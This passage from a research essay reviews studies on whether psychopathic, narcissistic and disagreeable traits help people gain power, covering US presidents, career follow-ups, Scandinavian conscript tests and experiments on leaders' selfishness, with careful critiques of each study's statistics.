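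The questionnaire measured the Big Five, not psychopathy, so the researchers estimated fearless dominance and impulsivity with formulas that had captured 68% to 79% of the differences in people's actual scores in earlier work. Experts rating the same president agreed fairly well about his fearless dominance (.56) but less well about his impulsivity (.34), so any effect of impulsivity would have been harder to detect.

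Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on boldness among the presidents, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt. William Howard Taft scored lowest, about three standard deviations below Theodore Roosevelt. Taft once told his wife that politics made him sick. He became president after Theodore Roosevelt chose him as his successor, and this support apparently made up for his lack of boldness.

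The researchers compared these scores with polls in which other historians judged the presidents' performance. In a 2009 poll of 62 historians by the television network C-SPAN, fearless dominance accounted for 3.6% of the differences in overall performance, a correlation of about .19. The figures were higher for public persuasiveness (6.4%), setting an agenda (5.4%) and handling crises (4.4%). Bolder presidents did not rank significantly higher on moral authority or administrative skill. A Siena College poll of 238 historians and two smaller British polls gave broadly similar results. These percentages are rough because the researchers calculated them using the number of ratings rather than the number of presidents, which was only 42.

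Impulsivity was unrelated to performance in the C-SPAN poll. But impulsive presidents were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress, and the experts thought them more tolerant of unethical conduct by subordinates. Bold presidents were no worse than others in either respect. Coldheartedness was mostly unrelated to the historians' verdicts, although colder presidents got lower marks for pursuing equal justice and for their ability to compromise.

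The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, so they may have remembered successful presidents as bolder than they were. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts did not know anyone would use their answers to measure boldness. That only partly removes the problem, because experts could still rate a president they admired as more assertive or calm. Extraversion also explains some of the result. After adjustment for it, boldness no longer clearly predicted overall performance in either American poll, though it still predicted a combined score from 12 older and newer polls.

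The study shows more about governing than about winning elections. Everyone in it had already become president, and bolder presidents were not significantly more likely to win re-election.

### Miller and Lynam's objection

The psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam accept that boldness is useful but deny that it is psychopathic. They pooled 61 samples of people who had taken the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and compared its two factors.

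| Correlation with | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Total score on other psychopathy tests | .16 | .51 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Substance use | .07 | .26 |
| Empathy | −.09 | −.23 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 | −.49 |
| Anxiety | −.35 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .50 | −.11 |

The two factors correlate at only .05, so a person's boldness barely predicts their impulsivity. People high in fearless dominance are outgoing and calm, no more aggressive than others and only slightly less agreeable. Miller and Lynam call this "stable extraversion" and regard it as a sign of mental health. In their reading of Cleckley, charm and calm matter only when they mask a severe disturbance.

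These figures are a strong argument against inferring callousness from boldness. They give little reason to suspect that someone who stays calm in a crisis and enjoys persuading people has worse traits.

### Boldness in combination

Lilienfeld, Patrick, Benning and colleagues defend the trait's place in psychopathy in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* (2012). They agree that boldness alone does not make someone a psychopath. In their view, the person must also be mean, disinhibited or both, so boldness need not predict antisocial conduct by itself. They also accuse Miller and Lynam of coming close to a circular argument, because if psychopathy is harmful by definition, no useful trait can be part of it, whatever the data show. Psychologists do not apply this rule to mania, which can involve energy and self-confidence as well as harm.

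Part of their evidence comes from prisoners whom the Psychopathy Checklist identified as psychopaths. These men fell into two groups, one calm and outgoing, the other angry and impulsive. The calm group scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on fearless dominance. But the researchers had estimated fearless dominance from the same questionnaire they used to form the groups, so the grouping itself produced some of this difference.

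Patrick and colleagues also point to Hare's self-report scale, whose section on callousness and manipulation correlates .53 with fearless dominance. Scores on another common questionnaire are almost unrelated to boldness. The difference probably arises because Hare's scale includes some bold traits and the other does not. Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy therefore depends partly on which test a researcher trusts. Patrick's group concede that the view that neither side is right may have some merit.

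A low correlation between boldness and bad behaviour cannot refute the claim that boldness is harmful when combined with traits such as callousness. Suppose half of a group is callous, and that boldness makes this half behave worse because they are not afraid of being caught, but makes the others behave better because they dare to stand up to bullies. If the two effects are equally strong, boldness will have no overall correlation with bad behaviour, although it makes callous people more dangerous.

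To test this, researchers must check whether the effect of boldness changes with the level of the other traits. Miller and Lynam found no study that had done so by 2011. Their own figures show only that adding the two factors together does not improve prediction. The inventory's total score correlated .31 with antisocial conduct, aggression and substance use combined, compared with .45 for self-centred impulsivity alone.

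*Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing* (Weiss, 2021) later examined such combinations in offenders. Weiss explains that supporters of the idea think boldness hides dishonesty and callousness, which gives people access to social networks and makes others easier to manipulate. Offenders are a poor group for testing this among the powerful because they have already been caught, whereas a bold and callous executive may do harm that never leads to an arrest.

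Boldness may also be more harmful than the pooled figures suggest. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* linked boldness to antisocial behaviour among Swedish prisoners, even after adjusting for meanness and disinhibition. *The Indirect Relationship Between Religious Practices and Egoism at Work* (2025) describes research by Sharpe and colleagues in which boldness was associated with rule-breaking, risky behaviour and violence, but only meanness and disinhibition were associated with low empathy. This suggests that some bold people cause trouble because they enjoy risk, not because they care less about others.

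The dispute continues. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (2026) keeps boldness as one of four parts of psychopathy, alongside disinhibition, lack of feeling and manipulation. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a 2026 review of dark traits in organisations, still finds little research on the possible benefits of psychopathy at work.

### Jobs, salaries and prestige

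*Do psychopathic traits predict professional success?* (Eisenbarth, Hart and Sedikides, 2018) tests for these benefits in ordinary careers. It examines whether fearless dominance, self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness, considered separately, predict job satisfaction and material success, such as salary, better than the Big Five alone.

A later study, *Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* (Eisenbarth, Hart and colleagues, 2022), started from earlier findings that fearless dominance helps careers and self-centred impulsivity harms them. It used occupational prestige as an objective measure of success. Impulsive people and coldhearted people both had less prestigious occupations, but after adjustment for age, gender, education and time in the job, only coldheartedness was still linked to lower prestige.

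That adjustment may hide some of the harm that impulsivity does. If a student drops out of university because she is impulsive and ends up in a low-status job, impulsivity has damaged her career by cutting her education short. Comparing her only with people who are equally educated would leave out this damage.

The results held a year later, but this adds little evidence because most people's occupations hardly change in a year. If coldheartedness correlated −.10 with prestige at the start, and prestige correlated .9 from one year to the next, we would expect a correlation of −.09 a year later even if coldheartedness had no further effect. Eisenbarth told PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with lower occupational prestige* (2022) that psychopathy is "not really an advantageous trait, in its full picture", and that the findings matched earlier ones despite different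 measures and a different country.

Prestige also differs from power. A scrapyard owner who manages fifty employees as he likes may have less prestige than a doctor who commands few people. Coldhearted people may also avoid medicine and teaching, as people high in the dark factor do, because they don't want to look after others. They would then hold less prestigious jobs on average, even if they were just as good as others at getting promoted.

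### What selection for boldness would do

If people win power through boldness, selection may favour calm risk-takers without much favouring the callous. Suppose boldness correlates .20 with success and there is one place for every 1,000 people. The winners will average 0.67 standard deviations above the population in boldness. In Miller and Lynam's data, fearless dominance correlates .23 with the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy, as measured by other tests. If callous and manipulative traits have no effect of their own on who wins, the winners will average only 0.15 standard deviations above the population on them. About 3% of winners will be more than two standard deviations above the population average on these traits, compared with 2.3% of the population. If callousness itself correlated .20 with success, about 9% of winners would be that callous.

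*Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment* (2024) traces boldness and meanness to a shared inherited tendency to feel little fear, while boldness is unrelated to disinhibition. Selecting leaders for boldness should therefore produce slightly meaner leaders but not more reckless ones.

A total psychopathy score would obscure the difference between the two factors. If fearless dominance correlated .20 with becoming a leader and self-centred impulsivity correlated −.10, a total that weighted them equally would correlate about (.20 − .10) / √2 = .07, which happens to be the figure used earlier for psychopathy and becoming a leader. So a small positive correlation for psychopathy as a whole could come entirely from its least harmful part.

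The presidents do not fit this reassuring account very well. Lilienfeld and colleagues compared them with ordinary people whom others had rated on the same questionnaire. The presidents averaged 0.42 standard deviations higher on fearless dominance and hardly differed on impulsivity (0.06). But they scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on the core interpersonal and emotional features of psychopathy, which include guiltlessness and glibness. Given the correlation of .23, their higher fearless dominance would account for a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations. Presidents who scored higher on these core features were also more likely to have won by a landslide, while the link between fearless dominance and landslides was too weak to be clear.

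Two biases may exaggerate the gap. All the presidents were men, who score higher than women on psychopathy, and the comparison group may have included women. The questionnaire is also designed for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who may judge a person more kindly than a historian would. But even if these biases account for half of the gap, the remainder is more than three times what boldness alone would produce.

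## Studies that measured personality before people had power

Researchers have compared people's personality test results with the power they later gained. Selfish, quarrelsome and manipulative students went on to gain about as much power at work as kinder students. Cynical employees became managers slightly less often than their colleagues. In Finland, men who later won elections had described themselves as more honest at about 18 than the average conscript did.

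Measuring traits first is the strongest test of selection short of an experiment, because later power can't have affected the earlier answers. The sample also includes people who failed to gain power, who are missing from studies of chief executives. The main weakness is that something already present at the start, such as sex or parental wealth, may affect both personality and career.

### Fourteen years after university

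Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) ran two studies of this kind, reported in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. Undergraduates and business students at American universities filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and in 2018 the researchers asked them about their jobs. The gap between the questionnaire and the follow-up was at least ten years and averaged 14. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, which left them little room to choose the analysis with the neatest result.

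The researchers were mainly interested in disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, selfish and deceitful, which all three dark traits share. The 457 people in the larger study rated their influence over important decisions and their ability to reward or punish subordinates. They also reported their level in the hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the total number of levels to compare small firms with large ones.

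More extraverted students went on to have more power (β = 0.25), but more disagreeable students did not (β = 0.045, too small to distinguish from zero). β is the difference in power, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on one trait but are equal on the other. In the smaller study, of 214 people, the figures were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.020 for disagreeableness. Roughly 58% of students above the median in extraversion would therefore end up above the median in power, compared with 51% of those above the median in disagreeableness.

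Anderson and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which disagreeableness might help people gain power. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones. The results were similar for men and women, in large and small organisations, and for people who changed jobs often or rarely. Participants also rated how harsh, suspicious and selfish their workplace was, since disagreeable people might do better among others like them. In the larger study, disagreeable people seemed to gain slightly more power in such workplaces, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and it was even smaller in the other study.

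These results rule out a large advantage for disagreeable people but not a small one. Combining the two studies gives a β of about 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The correlation of .07 between psychopathy and becoming a leader would fall within that interval. If we treat β as a correlation and suppose there is one top post for every 1,000 people, the winners would be 0.13 standard deviations more disagreeable than average with a β of 0.04, and nearly 0.4 with a β of 0.11.

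### Why aggression did not pay

To find out why disagreeable people gained no advantage, Anderson and colleagues asked 540 coworkers to rate the 214 participants, with two to four coworkers rating each one. The questions covered four kinds of behaviour that theorists think lead to power: intimidating people, building alliances with influential people, helping others and doing the job well. The researchers combined the coworkers' answers with the participants' own. The table shows how each behaviour correlated with power and with the traits measured about 14 years earlier.

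| Behaviour at work | Power | Earlier extraversion | Earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant and aggressive | .21 | .14 | .22 |
| Political | .49 | .37 | −.09 |
| Communal and generous | .36 | .21 | −.23 |
| Competent | .45 | .28 | −.11 |

Powerful people showed more aggressive, generous, competent and political behaviour, and so did extraverts. Disagreeable people were more aggressive, which was associated with more power, but also less generous, which was associated with less power. They did not clearly differ from others in competence or political behaviour.

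The two effects nearly cancel. Among equally generous people, those who were one standard deviation more aggressive had about 0.52 standard deviations more power. Among equally aggressive people, the corresponding figure for generosity was about 0.68. Multiplying these by the correlations with disagreeableness gives

aggression: .22 × .52 = +.11

generosity: −.23 × .68 = −.16

The net loss is too close to zero to matter. A disagreeable manager might get the money by shouting down a colleague in a budget meeting, but that colleague has no reason to recommend him when a more senior post opens two years later.

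The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that disagreeableness gives no advantage, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. People may become intimidating once they have subordinates who can't answer back. Coworkers who admire someone may rate that person as influential, able and kind. The participants also supplied the coworkers' email addresses, so a bully could leave out the people he had bullied.

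When Anderson and colleagues measured personality again in 2018, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. This gives little support to their suggestion that nasty bosses may have become nasty through holding power. If power had made its holders much more disagreeable, they should by then have scored higher than the rest. But participants described themselves, so the powerful may have changed without noticing or admitting it.

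### Missing people

In the larger study, 32.5% of the alumni the researchers emailed took part. The rate among those who received the email was probably higher, because many of the addresses were old. Those who took part had the same average personality scores as those who did not, which makes bias less likely but does not rule it out.

Suppose the researchers email 300 disagreeable and 300 agreeable alumni, and that 100 of the disagreeable ones are powerful compared with 60 of the agreeable ones. If 20 powerful people and 80 others reply from each group, the two groups will look equally powerful, even though disagreeable people make up half of the replies, just as they made up half of the people emailed. But this would require powerful disagreeable people to be half as likely to reply as other disagreeable people, and there is no particular reason to think they were.

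The larger study also left out people in organisations with fewer than five employees, including the self-employed. This would exclude disagreeable people who had fallen out with every employer and gone to work alone, making disagreeable people look more successful. The smaller study included such people and got almost the same result.

Few participants can have reached the very top. The two studies together had only 671 participants, who were about 38 years old on average. Even if graduates of these universities were ten times as likely as other people to reach the most powerful thousandth of the population, only about seven would have done so. Seven people hardly affect a correlation based on 671, so these studies could miss an effect even if disagreeableness helps or harms people competing to run large companies.

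### Cynics at work

In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren (2024) studied the cynical side of Machiavellianism separately from manipulation. They define cynicism as the belief that self-interest motivates everything people do, even acts that seem good.

Among 688 Dutch students, cynics wanted power more than others did (a correlation of .24). They seem to have wanted it partly to protect themselves, because cynicism was more closely linked to fear of exploitation (.49) than to willingness to exploit others (.35). Among 397 working adults, cynics did not clearly want power in general more than others did (.08), but they were more likely to endorse statements about dominating people, such as "I enjoy bending others to my will" (.30).

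People were also reluctant to follow cynics. In another of the studies, 173 students worked online in groups of three to six for half an hour. They thought up uses for a glass bottle and ranked survival equipment for a crash on the moon, and then each nominated another member as leader. The most cynical quarter received an average of 0.71 nominations, and the least cynical quarter received 1.26. Stavrova and colleagues describe the difference as threefold in their discussion, but by these averages it is about 1.8-fold. Extraversion had no effect on nominations (.01), which is unusual for research on leaderless groups, so people may value different qualities in a leader when they meet online.

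Stavrova and colleagues also used a national survey that followed 9,100 German workers for up to ten years. Of the 6,179 who supervised nobody at the start, 19.5% later took on a supervisory role. The researchers report that one standard deviation more cynicism lowered the probability of doing so by 1%. This is a small effect whether they mean percentage points, which would lower an average worker's chance from 19.5% to 18.5%, or 1% of the original chance, which would lower it to 19.3%.

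Even this small effect may partly reflect reverse causation, because being passed over for promotion may make people cynical. The workers were about 44 on average when the survey began, so many of those who still supervised nobody had already missed promotions. Testing people before they start work would rule this out better. The outcome is also a modest measure of power, since supervising a single trainee would count.

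In the same survey, agreeable workers were slightly less likely to become supervisors than others with the same level of cynicism. Distrust may therefore make people a little less likely to become supervisors, while a readiness to quarrel makes them more likely to. The evidence about quarrelling is thin, because the survey measured agreeableness with three questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent (a reliability of .52).

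### Conscripts who became politicians

Researchers can study political selection more closely in Finland because parties choose the candidates but voters choose among them individually. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) matched candidates in six municipal elections to the reasoning and personality tests they had taken as conscripts, typically at about 18. About 80% of Finnish men take these tests. The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the overall mean.

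| Test score | Other men | Losing candidates | Elected councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Dutifulness | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Sociability | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Self-confidence | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Dutifulness is the most relevant of these to dark traits. It measures honesty and respect for social norms, for example whether someone would return extra change to a shop. Candidates scored higher than other men, and winners scored higher than losers. In a separate sample, members of parliament scored about 0.9 standard deviations above other men. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about a third of councillors and fewer than one in five members of parliament are less dutiful than the average man.

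These conscripts had a motive to lie about their honesty, because the army uses the test results to choose future officers. The test therefore includes questions to detect people who exaggerate their virtues. Future politicians scored only slightly higher on these questions than other men, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so faking probably explains little of the difference in personality scores.

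Leadership motivation distinguished candidates from other men more than any other trait did. Jokela and colleagues found that, among men with the same scores on all the other tests, those one standard deviation higher in leadership motivation were about half a percentage point more likely to stand for office, which is a substantial difference when fewer than 2% of people stand. In the same comparison, more self-confident men were slightly less likely to stand, and less likely to win if they did. Self-confidence is only one part of narcissism, but this evidence suggests that it doesn't help men in Finnish local politics without the drive and sociability that often accompany it.

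Electing more men with high leadership motivation to a municipal council improved the municipality's finances. The researchers estimated this effect from elections in which candidates narrowly beat others from their own party, so chance largely decided who got the seat.

These results may depend heavily on how local Finnish politics works. In a survey after the 2017 election, about half of voters said they knew their chosen candidate personally. These voters could know candidates the way coworkers know each other, so a charming but dishonest neighbour would have trouble fooling them. Local parties also accept most people who offer to stand, so the gap between candidates and other men may come mainly from who volunteers. Jokela and colleagues could not separate the effect of volunteering from that of the parties' choices.

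The Finnish test has no scale for callousness or manipulation and hardly measures agreeableness, so it could miss a man who is honest about money but cold towards his family. The data also exclude women, who do not have to do military service.

Swedish enlistment records show a similar pattern for ability. Dal Bó and colleagues found that scores for intelligence and leadership potential rose from unsuccessful nominees to councillors, then to mayors and finally to members of parliament. Politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, so having privileged parents cannot fully explain their success. But the leadership score reflects qualities such as social maturity, energy and emotional stability, so a callous man who was bold and calm could still score well.

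### Conscripts who became chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used Swedish enlistment tests to study chief executives. According to the 2015 version of their paper, they had test records for more than a million men and identified which of them were chief executives decades later. The median chief executive of a large company had ranked in the top 5% of the population at age 18 on a combined measure of intelligence, non-cognitive ability and height. Non-cognitive ability most distinguished chief executives from people in other highly skilled professions.

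Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong if it means being in the top 5%, because half the heads of large companies were below that level. "Not sufficient" is easier to defend. Five per cent of a million men is 50,000, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden, so something else must decide which of them get the jobs. It could be luck, interest in business, family connections or ruthlessness, but we can't tell which from the enlistment scores.

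### Why narcissists can still have an advantage

Studies have found that narcissists have an advantage in gaining power but that disagreeable people in general do not. The main reason for the difference is that narcissists are usually extraverted as well as disagreeable. If extraversion brings power as strongly as Anderson and colleagues found (.25), then narcissism, which correlates .55 with extraversion, should correlate about .14 (.55 × .25) with power 14 years later, even if nothing else about narcissists helped them. Grijalva and colleagues found a similar correlation, .16, between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism have weaker links with extraversion, so they should give less of an advantage.

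The studies also measured different outcomes. Much of the evidence for narcissists' advantage comes from first impressions, whereas coworkers rated Anderson's participants and held unhelpfulness against them. This disadvantage should be smaller in careers made up of many short encounters, such as consultancy or national campaigning, and it could disappear for someone who didn't need supporters to take power.

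Differences in the level of office are harder to reconcile. The German workers needed only to supervise someone to count as having power, and most Finnish councillors keep their ordinary jobs. Finland's members of parliament were considerably more dutiful than its councillors, which is the reverse of what we might expect if the highest posts favoured dishonest people. American presidents seem to fit the opposite pattern, since experts rated them well above ordinary people on the core features of psychopathy. But the experts knew what the presidents had done, while the Finnish politicians described themselves before they entered politics. The countries also differ in how candidates win office, so these data can't show how much of the contrast comes from the presidency itself.

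## What power does to people who receive it without competing

In experiments with real money, people randomly given power take more for themselves the more power they have. It is less clear whether power changes their character or only gives them better opportunities. When other researchers repeated some well-known small experiments on the psychology of power with far more people, they did not get the same results.

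The best evidence comes from experiments that hand out power at random, which rules out selection. Hereditary rulers offer a rougher test.

### Three claims about power

People say that power corrupts, that it reveals character, and that it frees its holders to act on goals they already had. These claims have different implications, which the table shows for two people who gain control of a shared budget.

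| Claim | A selfish person | A generous person |
|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Takes more than before | Takes more than before |
| Power reveals character | Takes more than before | Takes no more than before |
| Power frees people to act on their goals | Takes more than before | Gives more than before |

All three predict that selfish people will behave worse, so only the behaviour of generous people can distinguish between the three. An average across all participants can hide power's effects. If power made half of them take ten points more and the other half give away ten points more, the average would not change.

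The third claim comes mostly from a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. They argued that people with power pursue rewards and act on impulse because others can do little to punish them, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. What powerful people then do depends on what they already wanted. Sturm and Antonakis (2014) review this research in *Interpersonal Power* and conclude that the effects of power are not always predictably bad.

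Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes two experiments. In one, students who had been thinking about a time when they had power were less likely to copy an example when drawing an alien creature. In the other, people who felt powerful were more likely to move or unplug an annoying fan. Neither act is corrupt, but the same readiness to act could lead one manager to bully a junior colleague and another to stop the bullying.

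### Kipnis's supervisors and the trouble with memories

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. He told half of them they could use several institutional powers to motivate their subordinates. Nearly all of these students used the powers, and they came to think less of the workers and to want less contact with them. Kipnis thought that supervisors who can reward or punish people take credit for whatever those people achieve, and so see them as less able.

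With 14 students in each group, a difference had to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only large effects. The result is also old, and researchers have hardly tried to repeat it.

Many later experiments used priming instead of giving anyone power. Participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and the researchers assumed that the memory would put them in the matching state of mind. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and three colleagues used this technique to argue that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

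In one of their experiments, 42 students did the writing task and then read a story about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emails the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would see the sarcasm. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.41, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

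Ebersole (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 participants, most of them students at about 20 universities. The difference in self-centredness between the high-power and low-power groups was 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. A randomly chosen participant from the high-power group would be more self-centred than one from the low-power group about 71% of the time in the original data and 51% of the time in the repetition.

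*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated a different experiment from the same paper, once in person and twice online. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio for the three samples was .85 (1 would mean no effect), with an interval from .55 to 1.33, so a modest effect is still possible.

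These failures count against priming more than against the idea that power changes people. Spending a few minutes remembering how they captained a school team doesn't give someone control over anybody. Mead (2018) cites evidence that people who recalled having power reported higher self-esteem, but people who received actual control over a group task did not. Participants may also guess what a priming experiment is about and answer accordingly. Experiments that give participants real power are therefore better evidence, even though there are fewer of them.

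### Leaders who could enrich themselves

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader made one decision about pay. The followers had no say in it and sat in the same room without knowing who their leader was. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise followers' pay by more than that, or take an extra 50 points and reduce followers' combined pay by 60.

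The researchers varied power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader made a selfish choice.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders, whom chance had put in that position, were twice as likely to be selfish as the least powerful.

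But the leaders' circumstances differed in more than power. With three followers, taking the extra 50 points cost each of them only 20 instead of 60, so the same act did less harm to any one person, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. And the fourth option was three times as lucrative as the third. To argue that power itself weakens people's scruples, they use a model in which

satisfaction = money − c × (amount taken beyond what the social norm allows)

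Here *c* is the guilt a leader feels for each point taken improperly, and the researchers assume that it falls as power grows. If guilt is proportional to the sum taken, a leader who refuses 50 points should also refuse 150, because the gain and the guilt both triple. The rise from 39% to 59% would then mean that *c* had fallen. But guilt may not grow in proportion to the sum. A leader who feels a fixed amount of guilt about taking anything, equivalent to losing 100 points, will refuse 50 and accept 150 without any change in how guilty she feels about taking points.

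The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. All leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after ten rounds the same 72 also gained the more lucrative option.

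Most leaders had said that taking the selfish option would be irresponsible. Of these leaders, 19% of those who gained power kept to that standard throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed low. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being selfish in every round of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among leaders whose power stayed low, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

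Most of that increase came with the larger prize. The extra followers alone raised the figure by only five percentage points, which could be due to chance, so temptation may again explain more than any change in the leaders. Even among leaders with little power, who had unchecked control over just one other person's pay, more than half broke their own standard at least once. A rise in power could not have corrupted them, because they never had one.

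### Whether good people are exempt

Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty on a scale where low scorers tend to be high in all three dark traits, though they did not measure the dark triad itself. Honest leaders were less selfish at the start, but as their power grew, their selfishness increased about as much as other leaders'. Of the three claims, this favours corruption, since generous people also became more selfish. However, 168 leaders are too few to rule out that honesty gives some protection.

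*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found, in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, that the effect of feeling powerful depended on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. People who felt powerful acted more selfishly if their moral identity was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. This fits the idea that power frees people to act on their existing goals. The researchers think attention explains the difference, because feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and made others less alert to it.

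The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. A person can feel powerful without having more to gain, whereas Bendahan's leaders had more to gain as their power grew. A strong moral identity may therefore restrain someone who only feels in charge but not someone who can gain 150 points. The survey also does not establish the direction of cause, since resisting temptation may make people feel more in command. On present evidence, it would be unwise to rely on a leader's good character to survive a large increase in unchecked power.

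### When power goes to those who want it

Studies that assign power at random measure its effect on the average participant, who differs from the typical office-holder. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports Mead's finding that giving people power increased the exploitative and entitled part of narcissism, in which they expect respect and think the rules do not apply to them. The effect was strongest in people with high testosterone. The university's summary describes them as the people who want power most, but their testosterone levels alone do not establish that.

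Bendahan and colleagues also found that power increased the growth of selfishness more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women on average, but the researchers controlled for sex, so the result does not simply reflect a difference between men and women.

If power most affects the people who most want it, experiments that choose leaders at random will understate its effect in real careers. For example, if power raised entitlement by 0.5 standard deviations in the tenth of people who want it most and by 0.1 in everyone else, an experiment that assigned power at random would find an average effect of 0.14. If nearly all real office-holders came from that tenth, the effect among them would be close to 0.5. Selection and the effect of power would then reinforce each other, and researchers would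 miss this if they studied only who gains power or only what power does to people.

The Stanford prison experiment has the same limitation. Zimbardo assigned the roles randomly, but only among people who had volunteered for a study of prison life. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* also points out that a small group of young men cannot represent the range of human personality. The experiment therefore cannot show how most people would have behaved as guards.

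The kind of power people get may also matter. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* (2018) separates power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to the first. A promotion usually brings both. Some people, such as the cynical students who feared exploitation, may seek authority mainly to protect themselves. If the distinction is right, an employer could avoid much of the harm by giving them more independence without putting anyone under them.

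### Leaders chosen by lot

Winning a contest could itself make a person arrogant. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested this in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020) with 864 students in Zurich, divided into groups of six. Everyone took a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third the leader was chosen by lottery, and in the rest the computer drew one of the three top scorers at random. Each leader then split a sum of money. The default gave the leader 220 points and each follower 190. The greediest option gave the leader 370 and each follower 10, so the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost 900 between them.

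The researchers expected competition to make overconfident people behave worse, because winning confirms their high opinion of themselves, whereas being chosen by lottery reminds them that they were lucky. They counted leaders who overestimated their own quiz scores as overconfident. The table shows how many leaders chose either of the two selfish options. The last two columns are calculated from the published regression.

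| How the leader was chosen | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the combined method cut selfish choices by overconfident leaders from 39% to 12%. They conclude that partly random selection reduces hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. But selfish choices by the other leaders rose from 20% to 43%, and the total barely changed. A follower left with 10 points is equally badly off whether or not the leader was overconfident.

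Dividing the leaders in this way has a further problem. The leaders estimated their scores after learning that they had been appointed, and someone who has just heard that they came first will probably guess higher. The overconfident leaders in the three conditions may therefore be different kinds of people, in which case random assignment no longer makes the comparison fair. It is also odd, given the researchers' own theory, that a pure lottery had so little effect on overconfident leaders (35%).

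The last column is more reliable, and it shows little evidence that winning a contest makes people abuse power. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because with only 48 leaders in each condition, a true difference of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected. A short quiz is also a poor substitute for competing for promotions over twenty years.

Choosing a leader by lottery removes competition, but it may also remove the respect people generally have for a leader who earned the post. The Kellogg School (2011) describes research by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Galinsky in which people in roles with power but little status tended to demean others. Leaders chosen at random may therefore behave worse than respected leaders with the same power. If so, experiments that assign power at random partly measure the effect of having power without respect, which a popular prime minister would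 not experience.

Historical lotteries made it harder for a few families to monopolise office, but their purpose was not to prevent arrogance. Classical Athens chose its council, judges and magistrates by lot, and Venice alternated lots and votes when it chose the doge, its head of state. In 1718 the University of Basel began to draw professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three, because powerful families had been interfering with appointments. Berger and colleagues copied this procedure in their experiment. These historical systems provide little evidence about whether people chosen by lot governed more modestly than elected ones would have.

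### Years in office and the hubris syndrome

Researchers cannot use experiments to study the effects of a decade in power, but they can test people before and after promotion. Anderson and colleagues retested people after about 14 years and found little sign that power had made them nastier.

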